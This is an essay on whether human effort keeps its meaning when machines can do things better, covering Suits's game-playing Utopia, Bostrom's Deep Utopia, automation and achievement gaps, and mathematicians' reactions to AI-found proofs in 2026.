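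People lose different things when their effort is no longer needed. A father whose feverish child gets better overnight without his help loses nothing. A pianist who can play a nocturne easily after twenty years of practice has lost nothing either, but she would miss playing it if somebody put on a record instead. A climber who could take a cable car finds the rock as steep as it was before the cable car existed, though she may find it harder to say why she is climbing it.

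### Suits's Utopia

Bernard Suits ends *The Grasshopper* with a world in which every end can arrive by itself. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay*, collects the details. Machines that people control by thought do all the work and supply yachts and diamonds on request. Doctors can cure every mental disturbance, lovers are as easy to come by as yachts, and people already have all the knowledge there is. Suits's argument about this world runs roughly as follows:

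1. Machines give people whatever they want as soon as they want it, so nobody has to do one thing for the sake of another.
2. Morality, art, love, friendship and inquiry depend on something being wrong or missing, so they would lapse too.
3. Without any effort, life would not be worth living.
4. Only games call for effort without being a means to anything further.
5. So only game playing would make life in Utopia worth living.
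6. The way people would live if they were free from every need is the ideal of existence.
7. So the ideal of existence is game playing.

Premise 2 is the boldest. Suits thinks nobody in Utopia could be wronged, so moral effort would have nothing to put right. He also argues, in a passage quoted in Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia*, that art takes frustrations, moral dilemmas and tragedies as its subject matter, and that Utopia would contain none of them.

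Premise 4 leaves people more to do than it seems to. A man who loves carpentry could still build a house by hand. Since robots could build one instantly, he would be choosing a less efficient method, as basketball players do when they dribble instead of carrying the ball. A scientist could work out an answer himself instead of looking it up. Suits regards both as playing games, and says the same about mending a sink and doing philosophy.

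Suits was unsure about premise 6. He thought the purpose of work was to make work unnecessary, because a sensible person gives up something good only to get something better and hopes eventually to give up nothing. The Marginalian quotes his comparison with preventive medicine, which also aims to make itself unnecessary. He therefore sometimes said that Utopia was inevitable rather than "ideally desirable", although he had called it the ideal of existence. *Utopia and the meaning of life* (Lopez Frias and Gimeno Monfort, 2019) treats Utopia as a way to argue that people should look for challenges worth meeting for their own sake. This is the most useful reading because the argument can then matter to people who will never own such machines.

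### Love, conversation and understanding

Premise 1 fails for some ends. One reviewer, in *The Grasshopper* (2018), objects that lovers, and even tennis partners, are people with desires of their own, and that perfect mental health would not make their desires match anyone else's. Other ends require a particular person's work. If the baker's sister wants a loaf that he made, no machine can supply one, so he has a reason to bake. But her wish has to be genuine. If she invented it to cheer him up, he would be right to feel slightly foolish when he found out.

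The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) adds that people who no longer lacked food or shelter would probably turn to other needs, such as status. It suggests that Suits is best read as describing a society with far fewer practical needs than ours, rather than none at all. His question about what people would do all day still makes sense in such a society.

Premise 2 confuses the subject of art with the circumstances of the people who enjoy it. Readers who have never seen a battle enjoy war novels, and much music is not about anyone's troubles. Archer and Wildman (2019) argue in *Playing with Art in Suits' Utopia* that some games require players to engage with artworks, so even people who only played games would engage with art. This is a good reply on Suits's own terms, but it concedes too much, because people who like songs would presumably go on listening to them whether or not a game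 required it.

To test premise 4, we can ask whether love, appreciation, conversation and understanding are, like games on Suits's definition, deliberately inefficient ways of reaching a goal. A father who loves his son isn't pursuing a goal inefficiently, and neither is a woman absorbed in a string quartet. Two friends who talk all evening might exchange the same information faster by telepathy, but they didn't meet to exchange information. Understanding is the closest to a game, because a student who works through a proof when a machine could put the understanding straight into her head is choosing the harder route. But once she understands the proof, she can enjoy thinking about it, and that isn't a game.

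The reviewer makes a similar point about learning an instrument. Suits could reply that a machine would produce the music, but wanting to hear music is different from wanting to play it.

In *Grasshopper Theology*, Carlson and Bolt report two attempts to show that games would still be better than other pastimes. Doug McLaughlin argues that games supply problems of just the right difficulty, which people need to have something interesting to do. Deborah Vossen suggests that newcomers to Utopia would travel, lie in the sun and play the trombone until they tired of these, then turn to games because games last longer. Carlson and Bolt connect this with one of Søren Kierkegaard's characters, who compares the cure for boredom to farming. A bored person can keep moving to new soil, as tourists do, or stay on the same plot and cultivate it differently. A golfer who plays the same course every week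 does the second, but so does someone who rereads a favourite novel or stays interested in her husband for forty years. This explains why some pursuits last, but doesn't show that only games do.

### The long way home

An example earlier in Suits's book raises a further problem for his Utopia. Smith takes the long way home. He rules out a shorter route, so he seems to be playing a game, but Suits wants to say that he need not be. Suits therefore defines inefficiency as using more than necessary of a limited resource. If Smith has all evening, walking further isn't inefficient, so he isn't playing a game.

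Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, turn this definition against him:

1. People play a game only if they adopt rules that make them less efficient.
2. A method can be less efficient only if it uses up something scarce.
3. Nothing is scarce in Utopia.
4. So nobody in Utopia can play a game.

Suits's sequel, *Return of the Grasshopper*, published posthumously in 2023, contains a possible answer. He describes games as machines that produce new kinds of scarcity without taking anything away from anyone. Playing cards are plentiful, but a card game allows only fifty-two. Erspamer and Ridge reply that this depends on the player's goal. If a golfer's goal is to get the ball into the hole, the Utopian machines can put it there for her, so nothing she needs is scarce. If her goal is to win, the rules do not keep her from any better way of winning, because nobody can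 win without following them.

Suits's definition of efficiency does create the contradiction, but Erspamer and Ridge avoid it by adopting Thomas Hurka's revision. In his version, people play a game when they accept its rules because the rules make the activity difficult. Hitting a ball into a distant hole is difficult however many balls there are.

With this repair, though, Suits's conclusion no longer follows, because much of what people did in Utopia would be neither work nor a game. On Hurka's version, a carpenter who builds a house to test himself is playing a game, but one who builds it because he likes handling wood is not. Nor is Smith when he walks home past the river for the view. Burke (2021) describes a similar case in *‘A vision of paradise lost’*. He and his friends have played about 400 rounds of golf without keeping score, and they try shots that no sensible golfer of their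 ability would attempt. Burke admits that Suits would call them triflers, but they seem to enjoy themselves very much.

### Oblivion or delusion

Suits doubted that people could bear to live in Utopia. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020), an article about Vossen's work, says Suits leaves his readers a choice between oblivion and delusion. People who think life is worth living only if they are useful might discover that they are not, and vanish as though they had never existed. Or they might keep up an illusion of scarcity and go on working, believing their survival depended on it. Vossen hopes to avoid both outcomes with games that aim at the absorbed state athletes call the zone. But Rico Medellin's case suggests that being absorbed in a task does not make it worth doing.

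According to Yorke, Suits predicted in later writings that some new Utopians would kill themselves. Others would need "occupational methadone", acting out their old jobs until they could enjoy better games. A movement of "ludic luddites" would try to bring back work by withholding labour-saving machines.

Yorke observes that, as a forecast, this fits badly with a world in which doctors can cure every mental disturbance. Perhaps Suits's real worry was that the unhappy Utopians would be right. They would be partly right about carpentry. If nobody will ever live in the house, the carpenter's care loses a condition of its value, as a cook's care does when nobody eats the stew. But the value of chess never depended on anyone needing a checkmate, so chess would be as good in Utopia as it is now.

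Premise 3 may also be too strong. Yorke suggests that people might learn a kind of boredom that is more like tranquillity, and Suits's sequel mentions nirvana as a possibility. Carlson and Bolt quote Blaise Pascal's remark that people are unhappy because they "cannot stay quietly in their own chamber". If Pascal was right to regard this as a defect, a cure for every mental disturbance should also cure restlessness, and the Utopians might not need games so badly.

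### Games that nobody has invented

Suits urged people to start the "immense work" of devising new games for Utopia now. Yorke infers that Suits cannot have thought the carpenter's kind of game would be enough, since carpentry already exists. If so, Suits's account of Utopia depends on the new games, and Yorke's criticism is a dilemma.

If the new games resemble ours, Utopians will get bored of them. Noughts and crosses is dull once a player knows how to avoid losing, and snakes and ladders gives players nothing to decide. People who knew everything knowable would find chess as simple as noughts and crosses. Yorke also excludes boxing and the board game Diplomacy, which depends on deceit, because nobody can come to harm or behave badly in Utopia. Suits's sequel rules out poker too, because Utopians would have nothing to lose. But if the new games are nothing like ours, we know nothing about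 them and have no reason to believe that playing them would be the ideal life. Suits expected Utopians to look back on today's game designers as physicists look back on people who thought everything was made of earth, air, fire and water.

Philosophical Disquisitions gives good answers to the first half. It would not matter if each game became boring in time, provided there was always another to play. Even if a machine has solved a game, humans may be unable to take in the solution. Diplomacy players all expect deceit, so they do not wrong one another by deceiving, and medicine could presumably heal injured boxers.

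The philosopher Joshua Rust answers the second half in *The intelligibility and adequacy of late-stage utopian games* (2024). He argues that people already know what the best Utopian games would be like, because they play what Suits called open games, where the aim is to keep playing rather than to win, as when two people try to keep a table-tennis rally going. One such game might be to invent more games. Open games also help with boredom, since they have no solution to find.

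Borge (2019), in *Suits’ Utopia and Human Sports*, thinks the thought experiment is irrelevant to the sports people play. According to Rust, Borge accepts that we can understand Utopian games but doubts that they would capture anyone's imagination. Rust thinks open games could hold the interest even of people who lived for ever. This is hard to judge, but the table-tennis players would at least need to care about the rally or about each other. Yorke, however, asks for more than anyone could supply. Nobody in 1800 could have described basketball, but people then could reasonably have expected their descendants to invent games worth playing.

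Another critic, Antunes, argues in *Utopia, “Game-Playing,” and Formalism* (2026) that Suits's definition of games and his Utopia both rest on formalism, roughly the view that rules alone determine what a game is, and that this may limit how well they apply to different societies. Ordinary experience supports this. People who have played for the same village cricket team for thirty years stay partly because of the team's history, the rival village and the friends they have made, none of which are mentioned in the laws of cricket.

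### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would be left to live for if people developed superintelligence safely and used it well. In the resulting "post-instrumental" condition, nobody would need human effort for any practical purpose. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant.

Shallow redundancy means that machines do all the paid work. Bostrom considers this a fairly superficial problem that a society could solve by teaching people to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation. He gives historical examples of groups that lived in roughly this way.

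Deep redundancy also affects what people do for themselves in their spare time. A woman who jogs to stay fit could have tiny robots condition her body while she slept. If she was learning Italian, a machine could edit her brain so that she woke up speaking it. But if she jogs because she likes running through the park at dawn, the robots give her no reason to stop. Deep redundancy takes away more of people's reasons for acting than shallow redundancy does, but only the reasons that depend on wanting a result.

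Bostrom is still optimistic. He argues that people could have intense pleasure and experiences of "heartrending beauty", which might make up for a shortage of meaning. They need not be passive either, because AI systems could design tasks that stretched their enhanced abilities, which he calls artificial purpose. This would suit people who enjoy games, but it would be less use to someone who misses being needed. She would know that the machines had set the task for her benefit, which would put her in the same position as the baker whose sister only pretended to want a loaf.

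Bostrom's more ambitious argument concerns Metz's theory that people gain meaning by directing their reason towards what is fundamental in human life. As Bostrom reads it, the theory requires people to orient themselves towards the good in a way that produces value, which they could not do if their efforts were redundant. But they could still be virtuous and love and appreciate the good things around them, with better opportunities to do so than people have now. Bostrom asks why that should not be enough for meaning. He sketches his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", on which a life can be meaningful without producing anything good.

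The recluse who studies the night sky and tells nobody supports Bostrom's view, because his life seems to have some meaning although he contributes nothing. It also wouldn't matter much if a machine had made people more appreciative. Someone who learned from a machine to hear what is good in Schubert's music would be right about the music, whereas Taylor's Sisyphus was mistaken about his stones, or at least had nothing in them to love.

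Loving people is harder to separate from doing things for them. A father in Bostrom's world would never have to get up in the night for his son. He might love the boy just as much, but he would have fewer ways to show it, and a child who never needed his father might not know him as well. Wolf also denies that admiration from a distance is enough. Appreciation could therefore give people some meaning, but probably not all the meaning they now get from looking after one another.

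Hammerton admires this part of the book but has several criticisms. Bostrom suggests that wonderful experiences might make up for lost meaning but does not explain how to weigh one against the other, so nobody can tell whether the exchange is a good one. He shows that at least one plausible theory allows for meaningful lives in his utopia, but he does not defend it systematically against its rivals. Hammerton allows that Bostrom may not have intended to write a technical work on value. He also thinks many readers will doubt that deep redundancy is an urgent problem. Bostrom says early on that civilisation may soon have to choose its future, and that extreme cases test people's values as a particle accelerator tests matter. But he never returns to these reasons, and the book has no conventional conclusion.

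The second reason is a good one, and it also applies to the rival theories. On most of them, the baker loses nearly all the worth of baking if the loaf simply arrives, but keeps much of it if he bakes anyway. The exceptions are theories on which meaning comes from contribution, because they favour easy work that someone needs over hard work that nobody needs. The table shows how much of the worth of his baking remains under each theory.

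| Account | The loaf arrives | He makes it easily, and there is no other loaf | He makes it the hard way, with a free loaf on the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting or caring (Frankfurt) | None, because he cared about baking and not only about bread | All, unless he cared about the challenge | All, as long as he still cares |
| Complete activity (Setiya) | None, because he isn't baking | All, because baking is complete at every moment, however easy it is | All, if baking is worth doing when nobody needs the bread |
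| Contribution (Martela, Smuts) | None, because he did not provide the bread | All, because his household benefits just as much | Almost none on a strict view, because they would have eaten anyway; Smuts would still credit him with feeding them |
| Reason and fundamental conditions (Metz) | None from baking, though he can still use his reason to understand and respect what is fundamental | As much as his reason contributes, which is more if he is skilled than if he presses a button | As much as his reason contributes, but bread explains little; a scientist who rediscovers a law keeps more |
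| Achievement (Bradford, Hirji) | None, because he did nothing | None for Bradford; for Hirji, a good deal if it takes his full skill, but none if a machine does the work | All that the difficulty adds for Bradford; for Hirji, it depends on how far he stretches his abilities |
| Struggle (Velleman, Kauppinen) | None, and his years of learning may look superfluous | None from today's loaf, but his skill redeems earlier failures | Some, if he can fail, though failure costs him little with another loaf to eat |
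| Games (Suits, Hurka) | None, because he has no obstacle to overcome | Little, because an easy task makes a poor game | All, if he bakes for the challenge |
| Loving the good (Wolf, Bostrom) | None for Wolf, because he only receives the bread; for Bostrom, he can still appreciate it | All, if he loves good bread and makes it well | Most, especially if somebody wants to eat what he makes |

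## When a machine can do it better

In the worlds that Suits and Bostrom describe, machines take over everything at once. In real life they have taken over one field at a time, and people in those fields can become unneeded, outclassed, or both. A person is unneeded when others could have the result without her, and outclassed when someone or something else does the same thing better. A nurse may be the slowest on her ward and still be badly needed because the ward is short of staff. A woman who runs round the park is slower than any bus, but nobody ever needed her to make the trip.

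### A champion retires

On 27 November 2019 the South Korean player Lee Sedol, winner of eighteen world titles at the board game Go, announced his retirement. In March 2016 he had lost a five-game match 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo. He told reporters that he could no longer compete with the machines, and that even as the number one player he would not be at the top. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, Danaher and Nyholm take his despair as a sign of what other workers may lose.

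AlphaGo outclassed Lee but did not make him unneeded, because nobody had ever needed him to win at Go. Being outclassed doesn't usually put people off a game. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, yet Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had reached 100 million members. Many of those accounts are probably idle, but chess has clearly not died out. Go professionals still compete for titles. Most players were never going to beat the champion anyway, and the game is as difficult for them as it was before.

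If Lee had wanted only to beat other people, he could have gone on doing so, just as sprinters still race although motorbikes are faster. But a leading Go player may also feel that he is finding out how well the game can be played. Lee lost that feeling, which most players never have. A motorbike is not a sprinter's rival, but AlphaGo was a rival in this search, and its play showed that the best human players had not got as far as they thought.

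The philosopher Carissa Véliz wrote that the AlphaGo match did not feel like a win for humanity the way conquering a disease or landing on the moon did. One could answer that people built AlphaGo. Danaher and Nyholm reply that its makers can't take credit for particular moves, because the program found strategies that surprised them. That is true, but building a program that could find such moves seems a greater achievement than winning any one game.

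### Achievement gaps

Danaher and Nyholm are mainly concerned with paid work. They adapt Bradford's account of achievement and judge an achievement by weighing four variables together:

1. **The value of the output.** A neutral result, such as a Go title, can be an achievement, but a more valuable result makes for a greater one.
2. **The person's causal contribution.** She must play a significant part and, as Bradford also requires, not by luck.
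3. **The cost to her.** This includes time and stress as well as effort. A professional may find a marathon easier than a first-timer does, but she has paid for it with years of training. Pointless costs do not count.
4. **Voluntariness.** Doing something freely usually adds to the achievement, though a man whom someone forces to run a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something.

They argue that automation reduces the first three and so opens "achievement gaps", places in working life where people can no longer achieve what they once could. How much a worker loses depends on which tasks the worker still does.

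| Arrangement | Value of the worker's output | Causal contribution | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine does the whole job | None | None | None |
| The worker maintains the machine | Lower, like the work of a touring musician's road crew | Indirect | Goes into a less valuable task |
| The machine gives the orders | Lower, because he has little room for independence or creativity | He carries out a plan that is not his | Lower, because he no longer plans; extra physical effort goes into a less valuable task |
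| The worker directs the machine | Mostly unchanged | Weaker if the machine finds its own methods, as AlphaGo did | Lower |

Automation changes voluntariness least, since most people already have to work to live and have few jobs to choose from.

An Uber driver might object that his work now requires more sacrifice, not less, because he drives longer hours to earn a decent wage. Danaher and Nyholm answer that those hours reflect poor pay and do not make his work a greater achievement. This is a good answer, and it is consistent with the earlier conclusion about writers who inject themselves with capsaicin.

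Danaher and Nyholm suggest four remedies. Employers could build up other sources of meaning, such as skill, friendship and control over one's work, although someone whose whole job is stapling paper may not care much about team spirit. Workers could add a human touch, such as by carving their own designs on factory-made tables, if customers want the carving. People could think of achievements as belonging to teams. Or they could look for achievement outside work, though Danaher and Nyholm admit that machines may create gaps in achievement there too.

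### Gaps, spread and swaps

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes two conclusions the argument could support. The weak one is that automation removes some chances for achievement at work, and the strong one is that it leaves fewer chances overall. Scripter accepts the weak conclusion but thinks the strong one needs the further premise that automation destroys more work offering such chances than it creates. Nobody has established that premise, and philosophers can't settle it by reflection.

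He describes two ways in which automation can add achievements. In achievement spread, a machine takes over part of a job, which lets less skilled people do the whole job better. A program that diagnoses cancer might let a doctor in rural West Virginia save patients she would otherwise have lost. In an achievement swap, the machine frees time for other tasks that are also worth achieving. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had taken over tedious calculations and left more time for building models, which is just as hard and more enjoyable.

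Scripter considers the objection that easy cures are not achievements. If a company gave everyone the power to heal by touch, many more people would recover, but no healer would have achieved much. He replies that real doctors would still have plenty of difficult things to do. He adds that diagnosis is only a means to healing, so a doctor who no longer diagnoses but gets better at healing has gained overall.

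This reply works only while the machine takes the smaller tasks and leaves the main one to the doctor, so Scripter limits his claim to the near and middle term. If a program could also choose the treatment, operate and comfort the patient, the doctor would be in nearly the same position as the healer with the magic touch. Her patients would have good reason to be pleased, which is why a gap in medicine is much easier to accept than one in a pursuit that people value mainly for its own sake.

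His other criticism concerns warehouse workers who follow a scanner's instructions about where to walk and what to pick up. Danaher and Nyholm say that these workers lose achievement. Scripter doubts that choosing a route through a warehouse was ever much of an achievement, and notes that the work is still physically hard. He thinks the workers mainly lose control over what they do, under a system that monitors them and can get them sacked. He calls this an "autonomy gap". The distinction matters because a manager who thought the problem was a lack of achievement might offer prizes for the fastest picker and leave the surveillance in place.

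### Mathematics in 2026

Pure mathematics is a harder test for Scripter's optimism. For decades it was a good example of achievement swaps. In *Reports of my death have been exaggerated*, the mathematician Hart (2026) recalls a 1970s paper whose authors checked a property by hand for groups, a kind of algebraic structure, with up to 12 elements. A generation later, she and her students used a computer to check the same property in thousands of groups, and the extra data helped them prove more general theorems. People still did the proving, but in 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems too.

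Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, lists the main results AI has produced in mathematics. In May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old geometry problem. In September OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carried a million-dollar prize. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. By Pagel's count, mathematicians had solved about three famous open problems a year since 2015, none of them with AI, while thirteen were solved in 2026, all with AI.

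In October, the MIT doctoral students Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions. Romero (2026) reports the results in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

| Question | Gloomier answer | Brighter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with mid-July | About 70% lower | 9% higher |
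| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a tenured job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

People chose whether to take part in the survey, and the researchers do not present the sample as representative, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026). Worried people may have been more likely to respond. The survey also came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood may have worsened since.

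About three-quarters of the mathematicians who answered the question said they would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. Some of this may be the same disappointment mathematicians have always felt when a colleague solved a problem first. The fall in motivation is harder to explain that way. It fits the experiments in which people enjoyed working alone less after working with AI, though these mathematicians have also had to worry about their careers.

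### What the proofs were for

Whether machines have taken away what was good about mathematics depends on what was good about it. Mathematicians have given at least four answers.

| What mathematics is for | What a machine's proof supplies | What it does not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | The theorem, and certainty that it is true | Nothing is missing |
| Human understanding | Something to study, and perhaps a clear explanation | The understanding, which a person has to reach |
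| A shared culture | New results to discuss and teach | People who care about the questions and about one another's ideas |
| Finding the proof oneself | Hints, and a check on one's own attempt | The experience of finding it |

**Theorems.** In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the English mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that a mathematician's function is to prove new theorems, and that explaining them is work for second-rate minds. If he was right, mathematicians in 2026 are like the father whose feverish child recovered without his help. *Navigating the AI crisis* (Aougab 2026) rejects one consequence of this view, that society should divide its money for mathematics according to who or what produces the most truth, whether a person, a computer or "a plank of wood".

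*A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) argues that theorems can't be the goal, because a computer or a monkey could produce them endlessly by applying rules to axioms. This doesn't quite refute Hardy, who wanted deep theorems, not just any theorems. Litt therefore imagines a much cleverer monkey that picks the most interesting questions, answers them and writes beautiful explanations. He thinks people would still need human mathematicians, because the monkey's work would not by itself make anyone understand the answers.

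**Human understanding.** The mathematician William Thurston wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", and Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems only the residue of the work. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, supports this view with the example of his second-best theorem, which was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He distinguishes "official math", the formal system in which people derive theorems from axioms, from "secret math", the intuition they use to decide where to look.

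The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that people can know something is true without understanding why. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Pagel, no human has read it, and Alpöge estimates that a readable version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, since computers had already verified it for the first 12 trillion relevant cases. Mathematicians most wanted to know why it is true, and that explanation is still somewhere in the 17 million lines. Some have begun to write a guide in ordinary mathematical language.

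A future AI system may well write a better guide to a proof than people can. They would learn from it as they do from a good textbook. But the system can't understand the proof for them, so the good of understanding it will always require people, although it won't require them to discover anything.

Many young mathematicians do not find that consoling. The fullest account of the survey, DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), reports that respondents most often chose mathematics to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty. Solving problems came third. Yet more than half said they would rather leave than spend their careers digesting and explaining proofs by AI. One respondent compared such a proof to a sound bridge between two mountain peaks. People can walk across it, but those who have never touched the rock in the valley will never really know why it had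 to be there.

This is plausible, because a person who has tried and failed to prove something usually sees the point of the final proof better than someone who only reads it. That is a reason to struggle with a problem before looking at the answer, as good students have always done with centuries-old theorems, but it doesn't show that a person must be the first to find a proof to understand it.

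In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) name four functions of mathematics: discovering fundamental truths, providing tools, developing people's minds, and forming part of human culture. They call the cultural function "irreducibly human" because a culture needs people to interpret mathematics and pass it on. They hope the profession will give up its "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete for priority and long lists of publications, and value deep understanding and good judgement instead.

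They seem right that a machine can't replace a community, but it can damage one. DeepTech describes a visitor who heard about a problem that a research group had struggled with for months, and agreed with the group to work on it without AI. A few days later he emailed them a complete AI-generated proof. Other respondents said they no longer talk about their current work at conferences or list open questions at the end of their papers. Friendly conversation about unfinished ideas was one of the best things about the subject, and it can decline even if no one thinks machines are better company.

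**Finding the proof oneself.** According to Boston Review, the Belgian mathematician Stefaan Vaes told his queen that mathematicians choose their profession "because we like it". Avigad (2026) says in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* that most of them enjoy thinking and live for the moments when they can get lost in a problem, in the shower or at a blackboard with a colleague. He fears AI will take these moments away, since it is hard to struggle with a question that ChatGPT could answer in seconds.

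Hart makes the same point about mathematics that Bradford makes about the climber and the helicopter. The comparison is helpful, but it covers only part of what mathematicians enjoy. A mathematician who spends a month on a problem that a machine has solved, without looking at the solution, can have the same frustration and the same moment of insight as if it were still open. But she can't discover something that nobody knew, or give other people a result they would otherwise lack. Researchers, unlike climbers, often supposed that other people were waiting for them to succeed, so they lose part of what made their efforts worthwhile.

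Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes a blog post in which Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas expressed this loss. He does not expect to be "actually needed to prove" a theorem ever again. Aaronson is grieving because he is no longer needed, whereas Lee had been outclassed. Being unneeded is worse for a mathematician who wanted to contribute, and being outclassed is worse for one who wanted to be the best. Someone who mainly loved the thinking can go on much as before, if she can resist asking a machine for the answer.

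### Jobs, credit and the work itself

Two days after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI company, told about 150 people at Berkeley that they might be entering a profession that would not exist. Quanta reports that the audience was angry and frustrated, and that he couldn't get through a single slide without new questions. People can be angry about losing a salary, credit or a reason to do mathematics, and these are easy to confuse.

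AI does threaten salaries. One respondent to the survey asked what a university would choose if a postdoctoral researcher cost $40,000 a year and AI for a professor cost $2,000. But this comparison is about what universities will pay for, not whether the researcher's work was worth doing for its own sake. Hart observes that weavers and blacksmiths lost their livelihoods to machines long ago. Weaving by hand did not become less absorbing when cloth became cheap, though far fewer people could afford to do it all day.

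Universities have mostly appointed and promoted mathematicians for being first to prove something, and this measure fails if a machine usually finds the proof first. Hart says she is slightly amused by colleagues who have suddenly discovered that explaining mathematics matters, since she has believed it for decades. They may be right even if their change of mind is convenient. If explaining and teaching were valuable all along, universities were wrong to give them so little credit.

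To separate these losses, suppose a young researcher had a guaranteed income for life and colleagues who admired her whatever she produced. She would no longer worry about money or status, but she might still be sad that nobody needed her proofs. Aaronson's remark suggests that this sadness is real, because he is an established professor. The sadness probably accounts for less of the survey's results than the headlines suggest, though, since most respondents were looking for their first job.

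Litt's fears are mainly about institutions. He gave a talk called *The End of Mathematics* about a future where machines do mathematics superbly but human understanding stalls, because universities no longer have a reason to keep people who understand it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as saying there is a chance that "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost", though he thinks the worst outcome unlikely. He hopes an explosion of new results will give people more to understand than ever. He wants to preserve seminars, chance conversations and students who knock on a professor's door, and is much less concerned about journals. He advises against retreating to whatever machines still do badly, such as building theories, because machines improve much faster than universities can change.

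This seems wise, but it depends on somebody being willing to pay. The baker can carry on with a few free hours on a Saturday, but a student may need years of full-time study before she can follow recent work in number theory. A salary isn't part of what makes mathematics worth doing, but few people could do much of it without one. Boston Review recalls that another Belgian, Pierre Deligne, decided on a career in research when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". Machines don't stop him from playing, but they make it harder to explain to a university why it should pay for the next person who wants to.
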